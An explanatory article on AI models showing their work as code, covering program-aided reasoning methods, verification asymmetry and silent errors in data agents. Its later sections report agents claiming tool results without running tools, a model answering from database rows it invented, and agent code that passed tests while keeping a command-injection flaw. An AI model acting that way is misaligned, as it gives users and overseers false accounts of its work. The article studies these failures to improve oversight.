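# Programs as checkable work: what running AI-written code proves and what it leaves open

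## What does it mean for an AI to show its work as a program?

An AI system can answer a question involving numbers, data or prediction by setting out its reasoning in words, or by writing a program, having a machine run it, and reporting the result. In the second case, its work is an executable artifact, meaning code that another party can run, with its data and environment, to regenerate the result. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, write such programs for tasks ranging from school arithmetic to statistical studies and models of factories. This is useful to anyone who has to rely on the answer, because they can run the code even if they don't trust its author. How much the run proves depends on what went into the program and how people interpret its output.

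### One question, two answers

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) is an early paper on program-aided reasoning, in which a language model writes a program for a problem and leaves an interpreter to compute the result. It includes a word problem about bakers who bake 200 loaves, sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and get 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves they have left. A language model answering in prose added 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracted both 132 and 6 from 200, and answered 62.

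Every sum in that answer is right, but the answer subtracts the 6 loaves returned to the bakery instead of adding them. The correct calculation is 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. A reader can find the error only by checking each sentence against the question, and the fluent wording makes it easy to miss.

A program for the same question might look like this:

```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
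returned = 6

sold = sold_morning + sold_afternoon
left = baked - sold + returned

print("sold:", sold)
print("left:", left)
```

The program prints 132 and 74. A checker can run it on her own machine, so she doesn't have to take the arithmetic on trust. She can also set `returned` to 60 and see whether the stock goes up, as it should. To test the same change with the prose answer, she would have to ask the model for a new answer, and it might reason differently the second time. The program also lets her find the single line that adds the returned loaves and check whether they should be added.

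The interpreter cannot do that last step for her. If the plus were a minus, the program would still run without errors and print 62. If the term were left out, on the assumption that a bakery throws returned bread away, it would print 68. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that handing the computation to an interpreter removes arithmetic slips but does not catch mistakes in translating the problem into code.

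### When checking is cheaper than doing

Showing work in a form that others can check matters for scalable oversight, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines as the problem of providing accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful AI models. Its example is a model that learns to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and determine which laws the company has violated. A supervisor who had to repeat all that reading for every answer would gain little from the model. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem for decades, in proof systems where a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" that the output of a hard computation is correct. These systems are useful only if checking the output takes less work than computing it.

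Checking work often takes less effort than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits people would take years, though anyone can propose it in a second. Writing work as code doesn't necessarily make it easy to check either. Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, following another person's script can take as long as writing one's own.

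*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one to psychology and computer science. Psychologists of memory distinguish recognising an item from recalling it, and computer scientists study whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The paper also cites work that found no gap between checking and producing answers on a set of factual questions, and other work in which language models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

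The appeal to NP is also weaker than it sounds, because NP includes, roughly, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A decent reply is that a person who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to check whatever she receives. If she can't understand the program, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. An overseer of AI systems can likewise refuse work that is too hard to check, and asking for code instead of prose is one way to do that.

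The overseer can also make work easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of test cases does much the same for a coding problem. Someone does the hard thinking once, and every later check is quick. A program instead splits the task between a machine, which does the calculation, and a person, who judges the choices that led to it.

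Running a program leaves some of the checking to a person, and that checking can be hard. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, discusses university mathematics, where students now face the overseer's problem with every answer a model gives them. Osano argues that some of this oversight is limited and takes little effort, while some requires nearly as much competence as constructing the work. When correctness depends on modelling assumptions or interpretation, students have no short check. A manager who receives a forecasting program has the same difficulty in deciding whether it leaves out anything that matters.

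*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, checking an answer must take far less work than producing it, and a system trained against the verifier must not be able to systematically get false claims accepted. The paper counts program execution among the few domains where such verifiers exist, alongside the rules of games and the small programs that check formal proofs. This is right for the claim "these ten lines print 74" but wrong for "the bakers had 74 loaves left", which is the claim people want.

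### From question to conclusion

Several steps separate those two claims, and an error can enter at any of them. The first step is the question. The second is formalisation, which turns the question from words into something a program can answer and includes choosing the data, definitions and method. The remaining steps are the inputs, the program, its execution, the output, the answer the AI states to its reader, and the conclusion about the world that the reader acts on. The bakery example is small enough to show every step.

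| Step | At the bakery | A way to go wrong | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How many loaves are left? | The manager meant loaves fit to sell | Asking the manager |
| Formalisation | Returned loaves count as stock | Treating returns as a further loss | Reading the method against the question |
| Inputs | 200, 93, 39 and 6 | Afternoon sales copied as 93 | The till records |
| Program | The ten lines | A minus sign typed for a plus | Reading the code; a test with a known answer |
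| Execution | The interpreter works through the lines | An arithmetic slip | Running the code |
| Output | The printed 74 | Reading the "sold" line as the stock | Looking at the labels and the code that prints them |
| Stated answer | "You have 74 loaves" | Writing 47 in the reply | Comparing the reply with the output |
| Conclusion | 74 loaves stand on the shelf | Somebody dropped a tray | Counting the loaves |

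Running the code checks only one of these links, which is that this program gives this output on these inputs. Everything else in the right-hand column requires a person, a record, a test that somebody wrote, or a look at the shelf. A machine can help with several of these, for instance by automatically comparing the reply with the output, but that is an additional check that someone had to design, not part of running the code itself.

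Errors at different steps can also produce the same wrong answer. A model might output 62 because it misinterpreted "returned", or because it interpreted the word correctly but typed the wrong sign. A checker has to know which happened to repair the work or judge how far to trust the next piece.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives an example from the far end of this chain. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not allowed for. The officers on duty judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired back.

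Smith mentions other false alarms that had different causes. An operator once loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that the system then happened to bring into service, and people briefly mistook the simulation for real data. This was a failure of inputs. On another occasion, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles, which was a failure of execution. Running the same program again on a sound machine would have exposed the faulty chip, but not the problem with the tape or the moon.

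Smith argued that a program never deals with the world directly, only with a model of it, and that a model has to leave things out to be usable. Sensors at traffic lights, for example, detect cars by their metal, so a cyclist whose bicycle has too little iron in it may wait a long time at a red light. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or description corresponds to its model. Smith wrote that there was no such theory of how the model relates to the world, and a proof that a program is correct doesn't address that relation. Since a proof can't show that the model fits the world, a successful run can't either.

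### What a checker needs to compare against

To judge whether a program is wrong, a checker needs a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. For the bakery, the specification might be that the result equals loaves baked, minus loaves sold, plus loaves returned. Most requests to an AI system don't include anything this exact. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between an informal request and the precise behaviour of the program the "intent gap", and proposes to narrow it by turning what users mean into specifications that a machine can check. These range from full mathematical descriptions to a few tests aimed at the most likely misreadings. For the bakery, it would be enough to test that 10 loaves baked, 4 sold and 1 returned gives 7, an answer the manager could confirm without reading any code.

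In larger systems, it can be unclear whose intentions count. Smith imagines a people who want peace and a president who takes that to mean a strong defence. Weapons designers and engineers interpret the goal in turn, until a technician is told to write a program that responds differently to two-volt and four-volt signals. The program may meet the technician's specification perfectly and still not do what anyone higher up intended.

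In software testing, an oracle is whatever a checker uses to decide that an output is right, such as a known answer or a trusted program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys where testers find oracles. A specification can serve as one, and so can an earlier version of the same software. Some faults, such as a crash, are wrong whatever the program is for, and the paper calls the oracle for these "implicit". When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output against informal expectations. A new question put to an AI system usually falls into this last group, because a person who already had the answer would seldom have asked.

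The implicit oracle therefore needs no extra work on any run, but it catches only failures with a visible sign. A silent error is a wrong result from code that ran without any sign of failure. The 62 that the altered bakery program prints is a silent error. If the program had stopped with an error message, someone would at least have had a reason to investigate.

### Calculations, analyses, simulations

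AI systems produce three broad kinds of programs for people to check, and short calculations are the simplest. In another example from Gao and colleagues, the question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The program lists only the vegetables, with their quantities, and adds these up to get 7. The interpreter does only the addition. The language model classified the items when it wrote the list, but the list is short enough for a reader to check at a glance.

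Data analyses are longer, and an agent often produces them. An agent is a language model that works over many steps, writing and running code and reading files by itself. Developers commonly run an agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where a bad command damages only the sandbox and not the owner's machine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes agents that edit software in this way. It says their work is unusually easy to inspect, because a record shows each change and tests serve as partial specifications that a machine can run, but that the checking is still incomplete.

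Analyzing data requires decisions that a bakery sum does not. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the ones an agent makes when it turns a question into code: which source to use, how much of it to include, what each field in a table means, and which statistical definition to apply. In the paper's example, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a rule for pairing the entries, so the software matched every row in one list with every row in the other and returned a table of 25 rows. Anyone who looks at the table will see that it is too long. But if the agent goes straight on to add up a column, the total will be five times too large, and the code will still run to the end.

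A simulation is a program that imitates a system to find out how it would behave. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) covers simulations that advance from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part or a vehicle reaching a loading point. Engineers use these models to decide how much capacity a production line needs before they build or change it. In one case, an agent rebuilt a model of a robotised welding workshop from a published study. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira explicitly assign the agent to build and test the model, and the simulator to execute it and run automated checks. The human modeller remains responsible for the question, the decision and the comparison with the real system. If the workshop has not been built yet, that comparison has to wait or rely on a similar existing workshop.

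## How does program-aided reasoning work, and what does it gain?

Program-aided reasoning began as a change to the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. Gao and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without retraining it. They put a few word problems solved by programs in the prompt, added a new problem, and ran the program Codex wrote. They called the method PAL, for program-aided language models.

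### One word problem, step by step

One of the solved problems in the prompt is about Olivia, who has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The question is how much money she has left. In place of an explanation, the prompt gives a short program, much like this one:

```
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3

spent = bagels * price
left = money - spent

print(left)
```

The answer, 8, appears nowhere in the prompt. Prompts with solved examples normally include the results, but Gao and colleagues left them out so that the model would write a program and stop. Given a new question, such as the one about the bakers' loaves, the model likewise writes a program without stating the result. Ordinary software then passes the program to a Python interpreter, which runs it once from top to bottom. For Olivia's problem, the interpreter multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts 15 from 23 and prints 8. That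 number becomes the answer without going back through the model.

Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, but they do affect the model's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in the examples with single letters, PAL's score on a standard set of problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. Writing each solution as a single expression, such as `23 - 5 * 3`, reduced the score more, to 47.8%. A human checker would also prefer to read programs with descriptive names and separate steps.

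### Where arithmetic is hard

That standard set is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 1,300 in its test portion. Gao and colleagues compared PAL with two other ways of prompting Codex. In one, the model answered immediately. In the other, called chain-of-thought prompting, it first wrote out its reasoning in words. They also made a harder version of GSM8K, GSM-HARD, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits.

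| How Codex answered | GSM8K, % solved | GSM-HARD, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| After reasoning in words | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| With a program that Python ran (PAL) | 72.0 | 61.2 |

The program scored about 6 points higher than reasoning in words on the original problems, and 38 points higher when the numbers were large. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of the model's written solutions, and in 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large number. In one pair, a bag marked 140 dollars had a 5% discount, and the model correctly took 95% of 140 to get 133. When the price became 3,921,772.0722 dollars, it again took 95%, but miscalculated the result as 3,730,654.0682 instead of about 3,725,683.

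Small errors also add up over many steps. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method developed at almost the same time as PAL, gives the example of a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time. After 50 additions, its chance of a correct total is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A Python loop does the 50 additions in two or three lines. The method raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports that often involve figures in the millions, and from 63.1% to 71.6% on GSM8K.

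The GSM-HARD result is weaker because most of its answer key came from PAL. Where a PAL program had solved the original problem, Gao and colleagues put the larger number into it and used the new output as the correct answer. A program that had been right by luck would carry its mistake into the key. They read 25 of the programs and found no such case, and the accuracy of reasoning in words fell too far for errors in the key to explain. But some of the questions no longer make sense. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the problem is to find how many are yellow. A program that follows the wording returns −46,593,607.

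PAL also lost almost 11 points on the harder set. The interpreter can't have caused that loss, because Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. Either the strange numbers led the model to write worse programs, or some answers in the key are wrong.

These scores are now out of date. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4, it already solved 92.0% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems by reasoning in words, so there was little room for improvement, and programs raised the score to 97.2%. The gain was larger on FinQA's financial questions, where programs raised GPT-4's score from 58.2% to 74.0%.

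### Why the code has to run

In 2022, nearly all of the benefit of program-aided reasoning depended on running the code. Gao and colleagues tested whether writing code helps by itself, perhaps by making a model think more carefully. They had Codex write the program and then predict its result without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K, barely better than when it answered immediately.

Models have since become much better at predicting what short programs do. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on programs in a small C-like language. On programs adapted from human-written code, typically 19 lines long, GPT-5-mini predicted the final values correctly every time and o3-mini did so 94% of the time. One could reasonably ask why anyone still needs the interpreter for a program like Olivia's.

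Thimmaiah and colleagues then changed the rules of the language by swapping the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction and a minus sign meant addition. They gave the models a formal definition of every operation, so a model that followed the definitions should have done about as well as before. With one style of definition, o3-mini fell from 100% to 41%, and GPT-5-mini from 99% to 79%. Several others dropped to single digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 97%. Difficulty with the notation doesn't explain these drops, because most of the models could match the formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test.

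The test shows that most of these models relied on a symbol's usual meaning even when they were given a different one. It exaggerates the everyday risk, since nobody writes ordinary Python with plus and minus swapped, but real code can also depart from habit, for instance when a library redefines an operator. Long programs caused errors even under the normal rules. On programs generated by a random testing tool, typically about 800 lines long with deep nesting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% without the definitions and 69% with them. When the models had to list every step of a short program's execution, the best score was 35%. Newer models may do better on all of these tasks, but an interpreter applies the language's actual rules at every step.

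### What else a machine can take over

PAL uses the interpreter mainly for arithmetic, counting and simple list handling. Chen and colleagues also use it for algebra. In one of their problems, the model only has to write a cubic equation for an unknown interest rate, and SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, solves it. The gains over reasoning in words were largest on problems involving equations, repetition, symbols and combinations, and close to zero on geometry and probability. Because running a model's code could delete files, Chen and colleagues blocked it from importing any further modules.

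*Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this division of labour. A language model translates the question into a symbolic form, and a deterministic solver works out the answer. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to logic puzzles. Solving a puzzle often means making an assumption, following it to a contradiction and backing up, so a list of instructions to carry out in order is a poor fit. Instead, the model describes the problem and a solver does the search. If a puzzle puts five books on a shelf with the blue one to the right of the yellow one, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes that the blue book's position is greater than the yellow book's. The solver then finds an arrangement that satisfies all the conditions. For other kinds of problem, *Logic-LM* uses a rule-based expert system, a theorem prover,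 or Z3, a Microsoft tool that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Pan and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% over reasoning in words across five sets of problems.

Logic-LM can also repair some of its own mistakes. If the solver rejects a formula, the model receives the error message and tries again. This catches badly formed statements, but if the model wrote "less than" where the puzzle meant "greater than", the formula would still be valid logic, so the solver would solve the wrong puzzle without reporting an error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the reasoning faithful only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

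Some questions can't be answered by code alone. For example, no one knows how to write a Python function that reliably detects sarcasm. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write a call to `is_sarcastic(sentence)` anyway. Python runs each line it can. When it reaches a line it can't run, the language model supplies a plausible return value and Python continues. If the task is to count the countries in a list of places someone has visited, the model supplies the country for each place and Python counts the countries. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that mix language and calculation, the method scored 84%, 12 points higher than reasoning in words.

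Chain of Code gives up some checkability for that reach. Re-running the count gives the same total from the same countries, but it doesn't check whether Baltimore is in the United States. To check that, a reader has to go through the model's contributions one by one. The record keeps them separate, so she knows which lines to read. PAL also relies on the model's judgements, as in the earlier list of vegetables, but the model writes them into the program before anything runs.

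### Training a model to use an interpreter

All of these methods rely on prompts. Developers now also train models for tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and running code. An interpreter runs each piece of code, and the output joins the text that the model continues from. The model may then write more code, change its approach or give an answer. PAL runs a finished program once, so it can't react to a surprising result. A model using tool-integrated reasoning can, and it can also try a guess on small cases before committing to it.

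*PruneTIR* (2026) lists work that teaches this skill by prompting, by training on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the average of the eight. The reward depended on the final answer, so a solution could earn full credit even if the code was flawed or the model ignored its output.

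The researchers tested the trained model on 512 very hard competition problems, allowing 256 attempts at each and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Of all 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter and 1.8% only by the text-only model, a net gain of 13.6 percentage points for the interpreter. The gap was widest on problems that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded as suited to a standard algorithm, but it was still about 9 points on those graded as depending mostly on mathematical insight.

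The comparison appears to be with Qwen3-8B before this training, so the 13.6 points may reflect both the tool and the training. Lin and Xu have a partial answer to this objection, because earlier research found that training in text alone tends to improve a model's first attempt without increasing what it can solve in hundreds of attempts. In practice, though, users rarely get 256 attempts, and without an answer key they couldn't tell which one had succeeded.

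Lin and Xu also tried to make the model run code earlier. They first added a small bonus for early code to the reward for correct answers. When all eight solutions to a problem were right, only the bonus distinguished them, and the training method scaled that small difference up to the size of an ordinary difference in reward. About half of the correct solutions then counted as worse than average and were penalized for running code late, and training became unstable. A version that limited the bonus worked. The model ran its first code after about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) instead of 4,000, and went from 1.3 rounds of code per problem to 3.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, didn't measurably change, even though a record with more code can look more thorough.

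Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not examined whether the training carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

### What fits within a token budget

Lin and Xu also argue mathematically that an interpreter enlarges what a model can do. In their argument, a strategy for solving a problem is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance, however small, of carrying it out within that budget. The budget includes the question, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

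A model with an interpreter has strictly more strategies available than a text-only model. It can use every text-only strategy by leaving the interpreter unused, and it can also use some that would not fit in the text-only model's token budget. Suppose the strategy is to check every whole number up to N. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, whether N is a hundred or ten million. A model working in words has to write out each check, so the number of tokens it needs grows in proportion to N. For any token budget, there is some N at which the written version no longer fits but the program still does.

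The argument assumes that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, and that as the problem grows, the program stays about the same length while the written solution gets longer. It also ignores computing time. The assumption about program length doesn't always hold. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single library call can solve. But the system has a million coefficients, and if they have to appear in the prompt, they use up the token budget before any work starts. The program is short only if it can read the coefficients from a file or generate them from a rule.

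A bigger gap is that the theorem treats strategies separately even when they give the same answer, while people want the answer. For example, a text-only model can't practically add the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time, but it can multiply 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halve the result. An interpreter helps most where no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't know it. The standard of "some chance, however small" is also low, because a model that could write the right program may nearly always write a wrong one.

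### What the guarantee leaves out

Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL's final answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". This is close to true by definition. If the program is right and Python works, the output is right, apart from small rounding effects, such as Python's answer of 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. The hard part is writing a correct program. PAL failed on 28% of GSM8K even though an interpreter did all its arithmetic, so those failures came from the programs. Taking the most common answer from 40 programs for each problem raised accuracy from 72% to 80.4%.

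A correct program may also not fully answer the question. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two trains set out towards each other, and the task is to find what time they meet. The program correctly returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. Chen and colleagues then have the language model convert this to 1:03 p.m.

Chen and colleagues also examined 198 of their programs' answers to numerical questions about financial tables and text, all of which had been marked wrong. In 47% of them, the program used the right calculation on the wrong values, for instance because the model had taken a number from the wrong place. In 33%, it had the right values but the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had both wrong. In the other 5%, they judged that the program was correct and the answer key was wrong. None of their categories is for arithmetic errors. A checker can find wrong inputs, the most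 common fault, only by going back to the source tables and text.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, measured formalisation and arithmetic separately. One of their problems asks what Weng earns in 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour. They asked models for the answer, for the expression 12 × (50/60) without its value, and for the value of that expression when it was given without the story. They also replaced the numbers with letters, making the right answer x × (y/60). When the models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, had to reply without reasoning in words, they were much better at setting up the expression than at computing it. Letting them reason raised their accuracy at computing by an average of 58.7 points, but their accuracy at setting up the problem in letters by only 6.7.

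This is good evidence for handing the computing to a machine, since computing was where these models were weakest. But a machine that computes perfectly would still get the wrong answer if the model set up the problem incorrectly. The largest Llama model set up 45.7% of the lettered problems correctly and the largest Qwen model 76.8%, so even with a perfect calculator the Qwen model would have got almost a quarter of them wrong. These are fairly small models by current standards, and another model both wrote the lettered problems and marked the results, agreeing with human markers 94% of the time. The test may also be too strict, because it asks for a single expression. In PAL, Codex did far better when it could build up a solution line by line, naming a quantity on each line.

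## What does a successful run prove?

A model can misread a problem and still write a program that finishes without an error. A successful run proves only that program P, given input x in environment E, produced output y. The environment is everything else that can affect the result, such as the Python version and installed libraries. Anyone with the same P, x and E should be able to get y again.

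A successful run doesn't prove that the program P expresses the question someone asked, that the input x describes the world, that the output y supports the conclusion a reader draws from it, or that P would be right on other inputs.

### Three orders and a duplicate

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent for last month's revenue and the average spend per customer. Customer A spent 100, B spent 200 and C spent 300, so the revenue is 600 and the average is 200. The agent also looks up each customer's city in a separate table. That table lists C twice, because C moved and nobody deleted the old address.

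```
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["A", "B", "C"],
                       "amount": [100, 200, 300]})
customers = pd.DataFrame({"customer": ["A", "B", "C", "C"],
                          "city": ["Leeds", "York", "Hull", "Bath"]})

joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer")
revenue = joined["amount"].sum()
mean = revenue / joined["customer"].nunique()

print("revenue:", revenue)
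print("mean per customer:", mean)
```

The `merge` line joins the tables by pairing every order with every row for the same customer. C's order matches two rows, so it appears twice and the program prints a revenue of 900. The program then divides by the number of different customers, still three, and prints a mean of 300. Python reports no error, because joins with several matches are legal and analysts often want them.

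Much larger versions of this error also run cleanly. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent averaging a geomagnetic index from three data files that had no column headings. The software took the first row of data as the headings, and the join then produced a table 260 times too long without raising an error. A separate monitor caught the problem by comparing row counts before and after.

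Now suppose that B also returned goods worth 60, and that the shop's records store refunds as positive numbers, so the program adds the 60 instead of subtracting it. Suppose too that the manager used "average" to mean the median, the amount spent by the middle customer. The program now prints a mean of 320, but the answer she wanted is 140.

| Errors still in the program | Printed answer |
|---|---|
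| Duplicate customer, refund added, mean instead of median | 320 |
| Refund added, mean instead of median | 220 |
| Mean instead of median | 180 |
| None | 140 |

All four versions finish normally, and each gives the same number when rerun. Fixing two of the errors can hide the third. If the agent corrects the refund and switches to the median of the customers' totals but leaves the duplicate in, C's total is 600 instead of 300. B is still in the middle, so the program prints 140, the correct answer. If the table had listed A twice instead, the same code would have printed 200. A line that stopped the program whenever the join added rows would catch the duplicate in both cases, but someone has to think of writing it.

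### Clean runs, wrong answers

Agents often make errors of this kind. An audit in *Fail Loudly* found that 405 of one data-analysis agent's 580 failed runs delivered a wrong result that looked normal. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of programs whose database queries return rows but answer the wrong question. A business report may give total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, or a clinical study may select patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis.

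Inputs can be wrong in ways that the run doesn't show. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested the effect of a single wrong value on agents that answered questions by calling simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Gurram intercepted an agent's first call, swapped in a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester for London, and compared the outcome with an untouched run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was 44.7 percentage points in the pairs where the altered call ran without error, though these are a selected group. The agents could detect the swap only from the tool's reply, which is difficult when a temperature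 for Manchester looks much like one for London.

Warning an agent about a suspect input may not help much. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies online data services that return a wrong result with no error message. In 64.4% of the runs where an agent received a warning about a count, it reported that count anyway. Agents tend to give a number if they can, but a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

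Even a correct output may not support the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose customers spent more in December, when they were offered a discount, than in November. A program can compute the increase correctly without showing that the discount, rather than holiday shopping, caused it.

The program may also fail on inputs that nobody tried, which matters most for security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive code. In one task, a program built a system command from text supplied by a user. An attacker could add a second command, such as one that deletes files, and the program would run it. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed its tests because they used only harmless text. Among 1,030 attempts, the researchers confirmed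 170 cases of insecure code that passed its checks. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, so we shouldn't expect the same rate elsewhere.

### Who ran the code, and where

The narrow claim about P, x, E and y also depends on the run having happened. In Gurram's experiments, agents reported results from tools without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. The harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results, caused much of this. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and never made the call. A better harness would remove many of these cases, but people didn't reliably spot them. In a sample of 85 records, at least two of the three human annotators accepted each of eight answers from agents that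 had run nothing. The annotators had only a description of each task to judge by, not the correct values.

A genuine run can also use invented data. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, tables and databases. On a task that asked for figures from four data files, IBM's Granite 4 Small sometimes created its own database tables, filled them with made-up rows and answered from those. Its queries really ran, and rerunning them on the same tables would give the same answers.

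A checker can avoid both problems by running the code herself on data from the original source. When she can't, she needs a record the agent couldn't alter. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the tools sign a receipt for every call. The signature covers the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If the model claims five results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is easy to detect. This works only if the agent can't access the signing key, and even then a query on Granite's made-up tables would get a valid receipt.

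An honest re-run can give a different y. Programs that use random numbers give results that vary from run to run unless they start from a recorded seed, a number that determines all the random numbers that follow. Most of Gurram's simulated tools took their seed from the details of the call, and replaying 10,396 stored calls reproduced every result, apart from the dates in forecasts. The calendar tool's answers, however, depended on what other agents had just booked, because simultaneous sessions shared one calendar. A program that reads a live database has the same problem.

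The order of a calculation can also change its result because of rounding. In Python, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Software that splits a long sum between processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but a program that tests whether this total exceeds 0.6 will get a different answer depending on the order.

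Changes in libraries can matter more. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, reports many cases of code that relied on outdated library features or functions that don't exist. Such code often stops with an error, which alerts the user, but a changed default is harder to notice. The machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of decision trees in its random forests from 10 to 100 in version 0.22, so a program that didn't specify a number could make different predictions after an update. A complete record of E therefore has to include version numbers.

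### Code that hides its own failure

A run can also look clean because the program has suppressed the signs of trouble. Python stops with an error when a program asks for a column that doesn't exist, unless the programmer has told it what to do instead:

```
try:
    ages = [float(row["age"]) for row in rows]
    average = sum(ages) / len(ages)
except Exception:
    average = 0.0
```

If the column is called `AGE_YRS`, the first attempt fails, and the program sets the average to 0.0 and carries on. This is a problem because `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, and the substituted value looks like a result. Catching errors is still often good practice, since a program that reads a thousand files shouldn't stop at one damaged file.

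Roig saw this happen when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had to count customers and average their ages. The model guessed the column name and wrote code that raised no error if the column was missing, so the code returned an average age of 0.0 or a count of zero customers. The model then usually read the output, flagged an average age of zero as impossible, looked up the real column names and corrected the code. It succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, and 21 of those successes involved this kind of recovery.

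The recovery worked because an average age can't be zero, but in many other cases zero is plausible even when it's wrong. In a database task with six questions, models filtered by guessed region codes, such as "SW", without checking which codes the table contained. The queries matched no rows, so the count was zero, and the models often accepted it. Some versions of the task were designed so that zero was correct, which meant a model couldn't treat every zero as a mistake. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three models, sometimes looked up the valid status codes after getting a zero but didn't do the same for locations. When a company was missing from the database, it sometimes used one with a similar name. A hint to examine the tables first, and to answer zero for a missing company, raised DeepSeek's success rate from 53% to 88%.

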